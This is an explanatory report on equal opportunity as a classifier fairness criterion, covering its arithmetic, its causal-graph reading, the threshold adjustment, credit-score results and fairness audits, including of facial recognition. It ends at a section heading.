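# Equal opportunity as a fairness criterion for classifiers, and its causal reading

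## What equal opportunity requires, and how a causal graph is read

Equal opportunity is a statistical fairness criterion for classifiers, which are rules that turn information about a person into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan or release a defendant. It requires that people who merit the favourable decision receive it at the same rate in every group. A person merits the favourable decision, in the narrow sense used here, when the outcome the classifier tries to predict turns out well, for instance when a borrower repays.

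Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), together with a stricter one, equalized odds, and applied both to credit scores. Psychometricians had already been studying the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s by examining how well the tests predict later performance, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2020). Such predictions now also inform lending, hiring and pretrial detention.

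Hiding the sensitive attribute from a classifier does little to make it fair, because other features can reveal the attribute. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of browsing histories. Visiting pinterest.com correlates only slightly with being female, but many such slight correlations together predict gender with high accuracy, so the gender column adds little information to the browsing history. For this reason, researchers are interested in criteria that apply to the decisions themselves.

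Some authors read equal opportunity causally, as the absence of a path, or of an arrow, from the sensitive attribute to the decision. Whether that reading is right depends on exactly what the criterion requires and what "path" means. The requirement is arithmetical and can be stated with a small example.

### A lender and two groups

A lender receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups. A denotes the applicant's group, Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if they would default, and D is 1 if the lender approves the loan.

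| | Group 1, would repay | Group 1, would default | Group 2, would repay | Group 2, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 8 | 24 | 7 |
| Denied | 12 | 32 | 6 | 63 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

The table requires knowing whether denied applicants would have repaid, which no real lender observes. It also treats repayment as a fixed fact about the applicant that the decision does not change. Under these assumptions, we can calculate four rates for each group.

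| Rate | Calculation | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | repayers ÷ all applicants | 60% | 30% |
| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 48/60 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |
| False positive rate | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 8/40 = 20% | 7/70 = 10% |
| Approval rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 56% | 31% |

Equal opportunity holds when the true positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), is the same for every group a. The rate is 80% in both groups, so the lender passes.

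Equalized odds holds when D is independent of A given Y. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means that true positive rates and false positive rates are each equal across groups. The lender doesn't satisfy equalized odds, because it approves 20% of the defaulters in Group 1 and 10% of those in Group 2.

Demographic parity holds when D is independent of A without conditioning on any other variable, so that both groups have the same approval rate. The lender also fails this criterion, because it approves 56% of one group and 31% of the other.

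The difference between equal opportunity and demographic parity lies in the conditioning. To condition on Y = 1 is to strike out the two columns of defaulters and compare what remains, 60 people in Group 1 and 30 in Group 2. That one set of repayers is twice the size of the other has no bearing on the result. It does have a bearing on the approval rate, which is an average of the two error-table rates weighted by the base rate:

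approval rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

This gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 for Group 1 and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31 for Group 2. If the lender approved 14 of Group 2's defaulters instead of 7, both error rates would be equal across the groups and equalized odds would hold, but the approval rates would still be 56% and 38%. The remaining 18-point gap comes from the difference in base rates alone.

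*Classification* defends a gap of that sort on the grounds that the outcome divides the population into "strata of equal claim to acceptance", so a lender may approve more people from a group in which more people have the claim. This defence holds only if repayment measures the claim, which the definition of the criterion assumes.

Suppose the classifier is perfect (D = Y), so that the lender approves everyone who would repay and nobody else. The true positive rate is then 100% and the false positive rate 0% in each group, so equal opportunity and equalized odds both hold, whatever the base rates. The approval rates equal the base rates, 60% and 30%, so demographic parity fails. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity, because they doubt that a sound test for discrimination would forbid the lender to be right about everybody. They add that demographic parity allows rules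 that look plainly unfair. Our lender could keep its careful selection in Group 1 and approve 56 members of Group 2 by lot. The approval rates would match, but about 17 of the 56 approved in Group 2 would repay, compared with 48 of the 56 in Group 1. Equal opportunity rules this out, because a repayer would have a 56% chance of a loan in Group 2 and an 80% chance in Group 1.

Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, think the argument from the perfect classifier owes much of its appeal to the binary setting and carries less weight when the outcome is continuous. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that if an unfair influence of A shaped the recorded outcome, a classifier that reproduces the outcome exactly also reproduces that influence, yet still satisfies equal opportunity. Under both objections,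 a perfect classifier still meets the criterion, but meeting it may be weaker evidence of fairness.

### Only the people with Y = 1 count

Equal opportunity constrains only the treatment of repayers. Hardt and colleagues state explicitly that it requires nothing for those who will default. If the 24 approved repayers of Group 2 stay fixed, the lender can approve any number of that group's 70 defaulters and still satisfy equal opportunity. Its approval rate in Group 2 is 24% if it denies all the defaulters and 94% if it approves them all. If it approves 32 of them, the rate is 56% and demographic parity also holds, but the false positive rate is about 46% in Group 2 and 20% in Group 1.

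Of these arrangements, only the one with 14 approved defaulters satisfies equalized odds. Equalized odds therefore implies equal opportunity, but not vice versa, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) also notes. The classifier in the worked example there fails both criteria. One group has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2, while in the other group both rates are 0.4. In this second group, the classifier approves good and bad cases at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about the outcome.

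Equal opportunity leaves out the defaulters, and whether that is a defect depends on how an undeserved approval affects the person who gets it. Nearly anyone would welcome a college place or release from detention. A loan may be less welcome, since Mitchell and colleagues observe that lending to someone who cannot repay can damage that person's credit score. On that view, a high false positive rate in one group harms that group, and equalized odds protects the group better. Equal opportunity is the weaker criterion, but Hardt and colleagues say that it typically leaves the decision-maker more room for accurate and profitable decisions.

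The coding of labels often causes confusion. In pretrial risk assessment, analysts usually write Y = 1 for a person whom the police arrest again and D = 1 for detention, so "positive" means the bad outcome. Equal treatment of the people who would not have been arrested again then means equal *false* positive rates. In this report, Y = 1 and D = 1 are always the favourable values. Another common mistake is to reverse the conditioning, confusing the share of repayers who get a loan, P(D = 1 | Y = 1), with the share of approved applicants who repay, P(Y = 1 | D = 1). Our lender approves 80% of repayers in both groups, but the share of approved applicants who repay is 48/56 (about 86%) in Group 1 and 24/31 (about 77%) in Group 2.

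A classifier can also satisfy all three criteria without predicting well. For example, a lender satisfies them by approving everyone, or by approving each applicant at random with the same probability.

### Chains, forks and colliders

The discussion so far has not covered how the lender reaches its decisions. Two lenders could produce identical tables, one by looking at payment histories and the other by looking at surnames and adjusting the results. We need a causal graph to describe the routes by which group membership affects decisions. Its nodes are variables, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop. Each variable's value is determined by its parents, which are the variables with arrows into it, and an independent random factor.

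Baer and colleagues use a lending graph that contains every structure needed here, and it fits on one line:

hair colour ← A → credit rating → Y ← interest rate

In this graph, group membership affects hair colour and credit rating, and credit rating and interest rate affect repayment. Interest rate is unrelated to group membership. The numbers that follow are invented to fit this graph and to reproduce the base rates of 60% and 30%.

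In a **chain** such as A → credit rating → Y, conditioning on the middle variable removes the dependence between the two ends. Suppose 80 of the 100 people in Group 1 and 20 of the 100 in Group 2 have a good rating, and the rest have a poor one. In both groups, 70% of people with good ratings repay and 20% of people with poor ratings do. Then 56 + 4 = 60 people repay in Group 1 and 14 + 16 = 30 in Group 2, so group and repayment are dependent. Among people with the same rating, however, the repayment rate is the same in both groups.

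In a **fork**, one variable causes two others, as in hair colour ← A → credit rating. Suppose 20 people in Group 1 and 80 in Group 2 have dark hair, and hair colour and rating are unrelated within each group. When the groups are pooled, 32 of the 100 dark-haired applicants have good ratings, compared with 68 of the 100 others. This association arises because hair colour and rating share a cause, not because either affects the other, and it vanishes when we condition on A by looking at one group at a time. Baer and colleagues remark that a lender using hair colour to predict repayment would in effect be using a noisy copy of A.

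In a **collider**, such as credit rating → Y ← interest rate, two arrows point into the middle variable. Here the rule is reversed, so the ends are independent until we condition on the middle, which makes them dependent. *Causality and Fairness* (2021), a lecture post, gives the example of two independent medical conditions, either of which is enough to send a person to hospital, where nothing else does. If each has a 10% probability, the chance that a hospital patient has the first condition is about 53%, since every patient has at least one of the two. Among patients known to have the second condition, that chance falls back to 10%, because the second condition already explains why they are in hospital.

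The same thing happens with loans. Suppose that each group has 100 applicants, that half of them, chosen at random, get a low interest rate, and that a low rate makes repayment easier. In Group 1, 36 of the 50 people with the low rate repay, as do 24 of the 50 with the high rate. In Group 2, the corresponding numbers are 24 and 6. Group and interest rate are unrelated among all applicants, but selecting on Y creates an association between them. Among repayers, 36 of 60 in Group 1 had the low rate (60%), compared with 24 of 30 in Group 2 (80%). Members of Group 2 have poorer ratings on the whole, so those who repaid are more likely to have had a low rate.

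### Open paths and d-separation

Larger graphs are assembled from these three pieces. A path between two variables is any sequence of adjacent arrows that connects them, and the arrows may point either way. Given a set Z of variables on which one conditions, a path is blocked if either of two things holds:

- it contains a variable in Z that is not a collider on that path, that is, the middle of a chain or of a fork;
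- it contains a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

A path that is not blocked is open. Two variables are d-separated given Z when Z blocks every path between them. The clause about descendants matters in practice. For example, a later credit report that records whether the loan went bad is a descendant of Y, so an analyst who keeps only people with clean reports unintentionally conditions in part on Y.

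On the path A → credit rating → Y ← interest rate, Y is a collider. When Z is empty, Y blocks the path, and group and interest rate are d-separated. Adding Y to Z opens the path, and adding credit rating as well blocks it again, this time at credit rating. The invented numbers can be chosen to match this exactly. Among repayers with good ratings, 32 of 56 in Group 1 and 8 of 14 in Group 2 had the low interest rate, which is 57% in each case.

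D-separation is useful because every d-separation in the graph implies a conditional independence in the data, provided that each variable depends only on its parents and on independent chance (the Markov condition). The appendix to *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) states the general form of this theorem, in which d-separation is equivalent to factorising the joint probability into one term per variable given its parents. DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears* summarises the idea as associating dependence with connectedness, and the difficulty is in defining which paths connect.

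The theorem only supports inferences from the graph to the data. An open path permits dependence but does not guarantee it, because the effects along two open paths may cancel exactly. Faithfulness is the assumption that no such cancellation occurs, so that variables joined by an open path are dependent. Writers often leave this assumption unstated. For example, the background section of *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) infers dependence directly from an open path, and Baer and colleagues point out that this step is not valid without faithfulness.

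According to the notebook *Graphical Causal Models*, the faithfulness assumption fails only through an "elaborate conspiracy" among the probability distributions, which almost any change in them would destroy. This is reassuring about natural processes, but less so about a decision rule deliberately tuned to make two rates equal. Baer and colleagues make an exception for variables constructed to cancel.

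### Seeing and intervening

Conditioning on a variable selects the people who already have a given value, whereas intervening on it sets the value from outside. In the graph, intervening means deleting every arrow into the variable, fixing its value, and letting the effects follow the remaining arrows. Judea Pearl writes this as do(), so P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) is the probability of repayment if X were set to x for everyone.

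In the lending example, hair colour is associated with repayment but has no effect on it. 36% of dark-haired applicants repay (12 from Group 1 and 24 from Group 2), compared with 54% of the others, a gap of 18 points. If we dyed everybody's hair dark, we would remove the arrow from A to hair colour. The repayment rate would still be 45%, as it was in the whole population, because no arrow leads from hair colour to anything else. Oneto and Chiappa explain that ordinary conditioning captures association along all the open paths between two variables, while a causal effect includes only the directed paths, on which every arrow points forward from cause to effect.

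Mitchell and colleagues report a disagreement about what it means to intervene on group membership, such as a person's race. Pearl allows statements about what would have happened had a person been white, without any account of how that might come about. The epidemiologists Hernán and Robins accept only interventions that one could specify, such as changing the name on a résumé. The two positions can give different graphs for the same case, since a name on a résumé affects an employer but not the applicant's schooling.

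### What "no path from A to D" can mean

The phrase at the centre of the causal reading has at least three senses, and a decision can satisfy one of them but fail another.

*No direct arrow* means that the decision does not respond to A itself once the features are held fixed. Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019) use "equal opportunities" in this sense in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, where applicants with the same test score should have the same chance of admission, whatever their sex. They distinguish this from equalized odds and allow sex to affect the decision through the test score. In our example, if a lender approves everyone with a good credit rating and nobody else, there is no arrow from A to D. The lender approves 80% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2, including 56 of the 60 repayers in Group 1 (93%) and 14 of the 30 in Group 2 (47%). Equal opportunity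 in the sense of equal true positive rates therefore fails by a wide margin.

*No directed path* from A to D also excludes indirect effects, such as the route A → credit rating → D. Intervening on A would then leave the decision unchanged. Counterfactual fairness is related to this condition, since it compares the actual decision with the one the same person would have received had their group been different and their features changed accordingly. A and D may still share a common cause. Mitchell and colleagues draw a graph in which a long historical process shapes both a person's race and their family's socioeconomic position at birth, and that position affects whether an employer hires them. A path like this, which leaves A by an arrow pointing into it, is called a back-door path. It carries association but no effect of A. Definitions of fairness in terms of causal effects permit such paths,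 but Mitchell and colleagues note that researchers on health disparities count the association through them as part of the disparity.

If no path between A and D is open, including back-door paths, then A and D are d-separated with nothing conditioned on. By the theorem they are then independent, which is demographic parity. Conversely, under faithfulness, independence implies that no path is open.

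Four simple lending rules illustrate how the senses differ. For the third, we assume that family wealth at birth and group membership share a historical cause and that neither affects the other.

| What the lender looks at | No direct arrow | No directed path | No open path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership itself | fails | fails | fails |
| Credit rating | holds | fails | fails |
| Family wealth at birth | holds | holds | fails |
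| Interest rate set by lot | holds | holds | holds |

Many graphs in the fairness literature, including the admissions graph of Wang and colleagues, have no arrow into A, so they have no back-door paths from A. When Z is empty, any path that leaves A along a forward arrow and later reverses direction is blocked, because it must pass through a collider. The last two columns of the table therefore coincide for such graphs, and "no effect" implies "independent". That inference is unsafe when A and the other variable share a common cause.

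Equal opportunity does not belong in any of these columns, because it conditions on Y and so depends on which paths are open given Y. If Y blocks every path from A to D, then D is independent of A given Y, so equalized odds and equal opportunity both hold. But a path that is closed in the population may be open among the repayers. The lender in the last row of the table approves exactly those applicants who drew the low interest rate. No open path leads from A to its decisions, and it approves half of each group, so demographic parity holds. Equal opportunity fails, however, because the lender approves 60% of the repayers in Group 1 and 80% of those in Group 2. This difference arises because repayment is a collider between credit rating and interest rate.

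The inference in the other direction is no safer. The lender in the opening table satisfies equal opportunity, but its false positive rates are 20% and 10%, so its decisions depend on A given Y. Some path from A to D must therefore be open given Y. No exact cancellation is involved, and assuming faithfulness would not reveal the path to someone who looked only at the true positive rates, because d-separation given Y concerns both values of the outcome and equal opportunity concerns only one.

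## Comparing error rates without a causal model

Someone checking a commercial credit score from the outside usually cannot see its formula or the data behind it, let alone draw a causal graph of it. They can see the scores and, later, who repaid. Hardt and colleagues designed equal opportunity for this situation. They call a test *oblivious* if it uses only the joint distribution of the decision (or score), the sensitive attribute and the true outcome. With two groups and yes-or-no values for D and Y, this distribution consists of eight numbers, the inner cells of the lender's table in the opening.

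Examining the classifier more closely means judging each of its features. A credit score may count how many bank accounts a person keeps, which may reflect culture, and so race, as well as reliability. Two analysts could disagree about how to interpret that feature, but they would calculate the same true positive rates from the same table. Hardt and colleagues deliberately avoid such interpretation, and their case for the criterion is strongest where the sides don't agree on a causal model.

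Demographic parity is also oblivious, and even easier to check, but it allows careless selection in one group and rules out the perfect classifier when base rates differ. Hardt and colleagues add that careless selection can happen without ill will, since a lender with little data on a group cannot tell that group's repayers from its defaulters. As a lender's predictions improve, its approval rates move towards the groups' unequal base rates and away from demographic parity. Better predictions do help a lender satisfy equal opportunity. If it approves at least 95% of the repayers in every group, its true positive rates cannot differ by more than five points.

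### One threshold for each group

Lenders commonly calculate a score and approve everyone above a threshold. The repair that Hardt and colleagues propose leaves the score alone and changes only the thresholds, so nobody has to retrain a model. Suppose the opening lender's 200 applicants have these (invented) scores:

| Score | Group 1, would repay | Group 1, would default | Group 2, would repay | Group 2, would default |
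|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 or more | 30 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 650–699 | 18 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| 600–649 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Under 600 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 63 |

With a single threshold of 650, the lender approves 48 of 60 repayers in Group 1 (80%) but 18 of 30 in Group 2 (60%).

1. For each group separately, calculate the false positive rate and the true positive rate at every possible threshold, and plot the first on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. The points trace the group's ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic), which runs from the bottom left corner, where the lender approves nobody, to the top right, where it approves everybody. Group 1's curve passes through (5%, 50%), (20%, 80%) and (45%, 90%), and Group 2's through (1.4%, 30%), (4.3%, 60%) and (10%, 80%).
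2. Draw a horizontal line at one true positive rate. Where it crosses a group's curve, read off the threshold. At 80%, the thresholds are 650 for Group 1 and 600 for Group 2.
3. Move the line up and down, add up the cost of wrong approvals and wrong denials at each height, and keep the cheapest. The cost is a convex function of the height, so a simple numerical search finds the minimum.

Suppose a default costs the lender twice what a repaid loan earns. The single threshold of 650 is then the most profitable choice, with 66 repaid loans and 11 defaults, for a profit of 66 − 22 = 44 units. The most profitable option that satisfies equal opportunity is the one at 80%, with 72 repaid loans and 15 defaults, for a profit of 72 − 30 = 42 units. The result is the table shown for the lender in the opening example.

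Equal opportunity needs no randomisation when each group's ROC curve is continuous, because it only requires the groups to have the same true positive rate. A continuous curve runs from the bottom of the plot to the top and passes through every true positive rate, so each group has a threshold that gives the chosen rate. If the score has few distinct values, some rates may not be achievable with a single threshold. For instance, no threshold in the table approves exactly 70% of repayers in either group, so a lender that wanted this rate would have to decide some applications at random.

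Equalized odds requires all groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, so they must sit at the same point of the plot. Their curves might meet only at the two corners, where the lender approves nobody or everybody. The lender can reach other points by choosing at random between two thresholds, which yields rates on the straight line between the corresponding points. With randomisation, the lender can reach any point that lies below the curves of all the groups and above the diagonal, which represents pure guessing, but no point above the lowest curve.

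Our lender could match Group 1's true positive rate of 80% and false positive rate of 20% in Group 2 by approving, at random, 34 of every 35 Group 2 applicants with scores of 600 or more and 4 of every 35 with lower scores. This discards some of the score's information about Group 2, and profit falls to 28 units. The lender makes 34 units if it instead raises Group 1's threshold to 700 and randomises in Group 2 until both groups have a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%. Equalized odds therefore costs this lender 10 of its 44 units, compared with 2 for equal opportunity. Fewer repayers in both groups get a loan than under the original single threshold.

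Hardt and colleagues prove that training a classifier to be fair from the start has no advantage over adjusting one afterwards if the score is the best possible one, that is, the true probability of repayment given the features and the group, P(Y = 1 | X, A). Suppose a classifier uses X and A and satisfies equal opportunity. We can replace each applicant's features with those of a randomly drawn person from the same group with the same score, and apply the classifier to the substitute. Given the score and the group, the features carry no further information about repayment, so the substitution doesn't change the joint distribution of D, A and Y. Every error rate and the expected loss therefore stay the same, and the new classifier depends only on the score and the group. The optimal fair classifier can therefore always be derived from the optimal score and A, and the same argument covers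 any other oblivious criterion.

Real scores only approximate the ideal one. The proof shows that if no single error adds more than one unit of loss, the repaired classifier's expected loss exceeds that of the best fair classifier built from the same features by at most 2√2 times the distance between the actual score and the ideal one. This distance is the largest difference between the two scores, over all thresholds, groups and outcomes, in the share of people who score above the threshold. If the features predict poorly, even the best fair classifier will be poor. The repair also requires the lender to know each applicant's group and to treat applicants with equal scores differently by group, which some critics reject outright.

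### What the criterion cost on real credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. The sensitive attribute was race, with four values: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. They counted a person as in default if the person left a debt on at least one account unpaid for 90 days or more in the following 18 to 24 months. They had no individual applications and used only the distribution of scores in each group, the repayment rate at each score and the size of each group.

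They then imagined a lender that breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which is the rate at a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. For this lender, a wrong approval costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a wrong denial. They calculated the most profitable thresholds under five rules.

| Rule | How the lender sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
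| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everyone, at which 82% overall do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | For each group, so that the same share of non-defaulters qualifies | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two per group, with random approval between them, so that both error rates match | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | For each group, so that the same share of all members qualifies | 69.8% |

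The race-blind lender gave up almost no profit but did little for black applicants who would repay. Under both the race-blind and maximum-profit rules, they had a much harder time qualifying than white or Asian applicants who would repay. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. Equal opportunity removed it by construction and cost 7.2% of the profit, compared with 30.2% for demographic parity.

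The large difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds arises because the score separated repayers from defaulters best among white borrowers, who were the majority. An equal opportunity lender can use that accuracy to turn away more white defaulters. Equalized odds forbids this, so the lender must classify everyone as badly as it classifies the group that is hardest to classify.

These percentages are for one score and one cost ratio, and they also depend on the choice of outcome. A default rate of 18% on *any* account corresponds to about 2% on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader outcome because it shows the difference between the two criteria more clearly, so the gap between 92.8% and 80.2% is probably wider than a typical lender would see.

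### Who pays for poor predictions

The study also supports the argument that a profit-maximising lender has little incentive to improve a score that predicts badly for a small group. The lender finds few people in the group whose chance of repaying clearly exceeds 82%, so it rejects most of the group, including many who would have repaid. Studying the group would cost money and bring in few customers. The harm falls on the rejected applicants who would have repaid, and they can do nothing to improve the lender's predictions.

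Under equal opportunity, the lender has to lower that group's threshold until its repayers get loans as often as everyone else's. It then also approves more of the group's defaulters and loses money on them. This shifts the burden of poor prediction to the lender and gives it an incentive to reduce its losses by collecting better data or finding features that track repayment more directly. Hardt and colleagues consider the incentive much stronger under equalized odds, where one badly predicted group, however small, limits the accuracy that the lender may use for everybody. For the same reason, they recommend adjusting thresholds only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

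The incentive argument is about how lenders would respond, but the credit-score study did not observe any lender's response. A lender could also lower its losses by advertising less to the group, because equal opportunity only covers people who apply.

Hardt and colleagues caution that the criterion cannot prove a classifier fair or unfair, partly because, as they prove, two quite different mechanisms can generate identical data. They offer it as a way to find concerns for people who know the field to investigate. Some recent users repeat this caution. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that read retinal images, reports the difference in true positive rates between two groups as the "equal opportunity gap", but calls it a descriptive diagnostic and not an estimate of causal fairness.

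### The price of the last few points

The credit-score study measured the loss from imposing each criterion in full. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) examined how the loss in utility changes as a classifier approaches equalized odds, which Xu calls separation. The paper measures both utility and violations of separation with mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Utility is I(D; Y), the information that the decision D carries about the true outcome Y. Violation is I(D; A | Y), the information that the decision still carries about the group A once the outcome is known, and it is zero exactly when equalized odds holds.

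The highest utility achievable at each level of violation forms a frontier. Xu proves that this frontier is concave if the decision-maker may randomise openly. If a public coin toss decides which of two classifiers to use, the mixture's utility and violation are weighted averages of the two classifiers' values. Every point on the straight line between the two classifiers is therefore attainable, and the frontier cannot fall below that line. On a concave frontier, each further reduction in violation lowers utility by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size, so the last steps to exact equality lower it the most.

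How sharply utility falls as violation nears zero depends on the data. On a bank marketing dataset of about 45,000 records, it dropped steeply, but allowing a very small violation recovered nearly all of the lost utility. On Adult, a census dataset, and COMPAS, a dataset on the risk of reoffending, utility declined gently throughout. In cases like the first, a regulator who demands exactly equal rates may cause a far greater loss of utility than one who accepts a small gap. Because equal opportunity is the weaker criterion, Xu's frontiers also set an upper limit on the utility lost by satisfying it.

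Xu also gives conditions under which this loss of predictive information is unavoidable. Suppose the features are independent of the group given the outcome, and every combination of group and outcome is possible. Then the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds carries no more information about the outcome than the best classifier that ignores the group. The decision-maker has to give up whatever group membership would add to the prediction. The Adult results fit this pattern. A model without access to the sensitive attribute had almost no violation, while a model with access predicted better but had a positive violation. Xu acknowledges that raw data seldom meet the independence condition exactly.

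In Xu's experiments on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, several training methods produced yes-or-no decisions with little fairness violation, although the underlying probabilities still depended on the sensitive attribute. Tests of the final decisions alone can miss this dependence. A lender using such a classifier could pass one audit and fail the next after changing its decision threshold.

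### Auditing with true positive rates

The 2016 repair is still used. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) includes it among the methods an audit compares, with group-specific thresholds fitted on a quarter of the data. Other studies use equal opportunity only as a metric. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) had ten language models decide on loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States. They measured demographic parity and equal opportunity between men and women.

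A language model can receive the same applicant's data as a list of fields or as an English sentence, and this choice affected both accuracy and fairness. Two sentence-like formats tended to give more accurate predictions but larger disparities. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved accuracy, but its effect on fairness varied by country. The models were from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 generation or older, so their accuracy is weak evidence about current systems. The sensitivity to format still matters for auditors, because an error-rate gap measured with one format may not hold for another.

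Equal opportunity is also harder to measure than demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues assumed that the eight numbers were known exactly, but an auditor has to estimate them, and only people with Y = 1 count towards the true positive rate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that this smaller sample made confidence intervals on Adult and COMPAS wider for equal opportunity than for demographic parity. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tested audits that query a model until they have enough evidence for a verdict. Two models had true gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 percentage points, both above the permitted limit, yet the audits often used up their budget without reaching a conclusion. An auditor can also calculate demographic parity without knowing any true outcomes. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes it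 as a standard choice for auditing language models from the outside.

### A deployed system with two audits

British police forces use live facial recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. Essex Police commissioned two independent audits of its software, Corsight's Apollo 4. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software on street footage from 2022 in which 401 recruited subjects walked past police cameras. At a match threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of the appearances by people on the watchlist. The rate was highest for Black men, at 94%, and lowest for white men, at 86%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

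The University of Cambridge ran the other audit, in which 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system identified only about half of those on the watchlist and was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. Both audits found a gap in the same direction, but only Cambridge's was statistically significant. The laboratory's non-significant result does not establish that the rates are equal, particularly because its test included only 51 Black men and 86 white men. The laboratory also found that recognition rates varied with conditions on the street, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus, a slightly wider spread than the one between demographic groups.

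Applying equal opportunity to these rates takes care because an alert, like pretrial detention, is usually unfavourable to the person concerned. Most people with Y = 1 are passers-by who are not on the watchlist, and the favourable decision is to leave them alone. Equal opportunity for them means equal rates of *false* alerts. Comparing the audits' true positive rates across groups instead shows how evenly the system catches wanted people. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) also lists missing people among those on its watchlists. For them, being found may be the favourable outcome, in which case the true positive rate is the right one to compare.

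False alerts were rare in both audits. At a threshold of 55, the National Physical Laboratory recorded them for three of its subjects. Its watchlist held 180,000 faces, ten times the larger of the two sizes it considered realistic. At thresholds of 50 and below, the differences between groups became statistically significant. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge audit were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. If errors fell on participants at random, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. The Cambridge researchers considered chance alone an unlikely explanation. Essex Police nevertheless states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

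Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results and asked the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, about the threshold. He advised against setting it below 50 except in exceptional cases, because false alerts would increase, and against setting it above 55, because the system would miss more offenders. The force set the threshold at 55 for everyone, without the group-specific thresholds of the 2016 repair, and resumed deployments in April 2026, as Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports.

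## When equal opportunity reduces to independence from the sensitive attribute

An auditor can compare true positive rates without a causal graph, but a causal reading of equal opportunity requires one. On that reading, whether a classifier that satisfies equal opportunity also satisfies demographic parity, meaning that its decisions are independent of the sensitive attribute, depends mostly on where the true outcome sits in the graph, and above all on whether the classifier uses any consequence of the outcome.

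### Four graphs

Four small graphs produce every combination of the two criteria. Each has a single yes-or-no feature X, and the lender approves exactly the people who have it (D = X). The numbers are invented, and each cell gives the rate for Group 1, then Group 2.

| Graph | Base rate | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
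| No link: Y ← X → D, with A joined to nothing | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | holds | holds |
| Outcome first: A → Y → X → D | 60%, 40% | 56%, 44% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | fails | holds |
| Features first: A → X → Y, X → D | 62%, 44% | 70%, 40% | 90.3%, 72.7% | 36.8%, 14.3% | fails | fails |
| Collider: A → Y ← X → D | 100%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 100% | no defaulters, 0% | holds | fails |

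In the graph with no link, group membership is unrelated to the feature, the outcome and the decision, so every rate is the same in both groups.

In the outcome-first graph, the outcome causes the feature, as when a person's occupation shows in their browsing history. In both groups, 80% of people with Y = 1 have the feature, as do 20% of people with Y = 0. Y is in the middle of the only path from A to D, so conditioning on Y blocks that path and equalized odds holds. Without conditioning, the path is open, and the groups' base rates of 60% and 40% lead to unequal approval rates of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%.

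The features-first graph is the usual lending case. Suppose that 70 of 100 people in Group 1 and 40 of 100 in Group 2 have a good credit rating, and that 80% of people with good ratings repay, compared with 20% of the rest. Group 1 then has 56 repayers with good ratings and 6 with poor ones, while Group 2 has 32 and 12. A lender that approves only people with good ratings therefore approves 56 of the 62 repayers in Group 1 and 32 of the 44 in Group 2. The lender treats everyone with the same rating alike, but a repayer in Group 2 is more likely to have a poor rating.

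For the collider graph, suppose half of each group has a steady income, and the lender approves only those people. A public scheme pays off the loan of anyone in Group 1 who cannot pay, while members of Group 2 repay only if they have a steady income. In symbols, Y = X or A, with A = 1 for Group 1. Everyone in Group 1 therefore counts as a repayer, but the lender approves only half of them. In Group 2, the lender approves all the repayers, since they are the people with a steady income.

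Neither criterion therefore implies the other in general. An implication needs further assumptions about the graph.

### A proof for outcomes that come last

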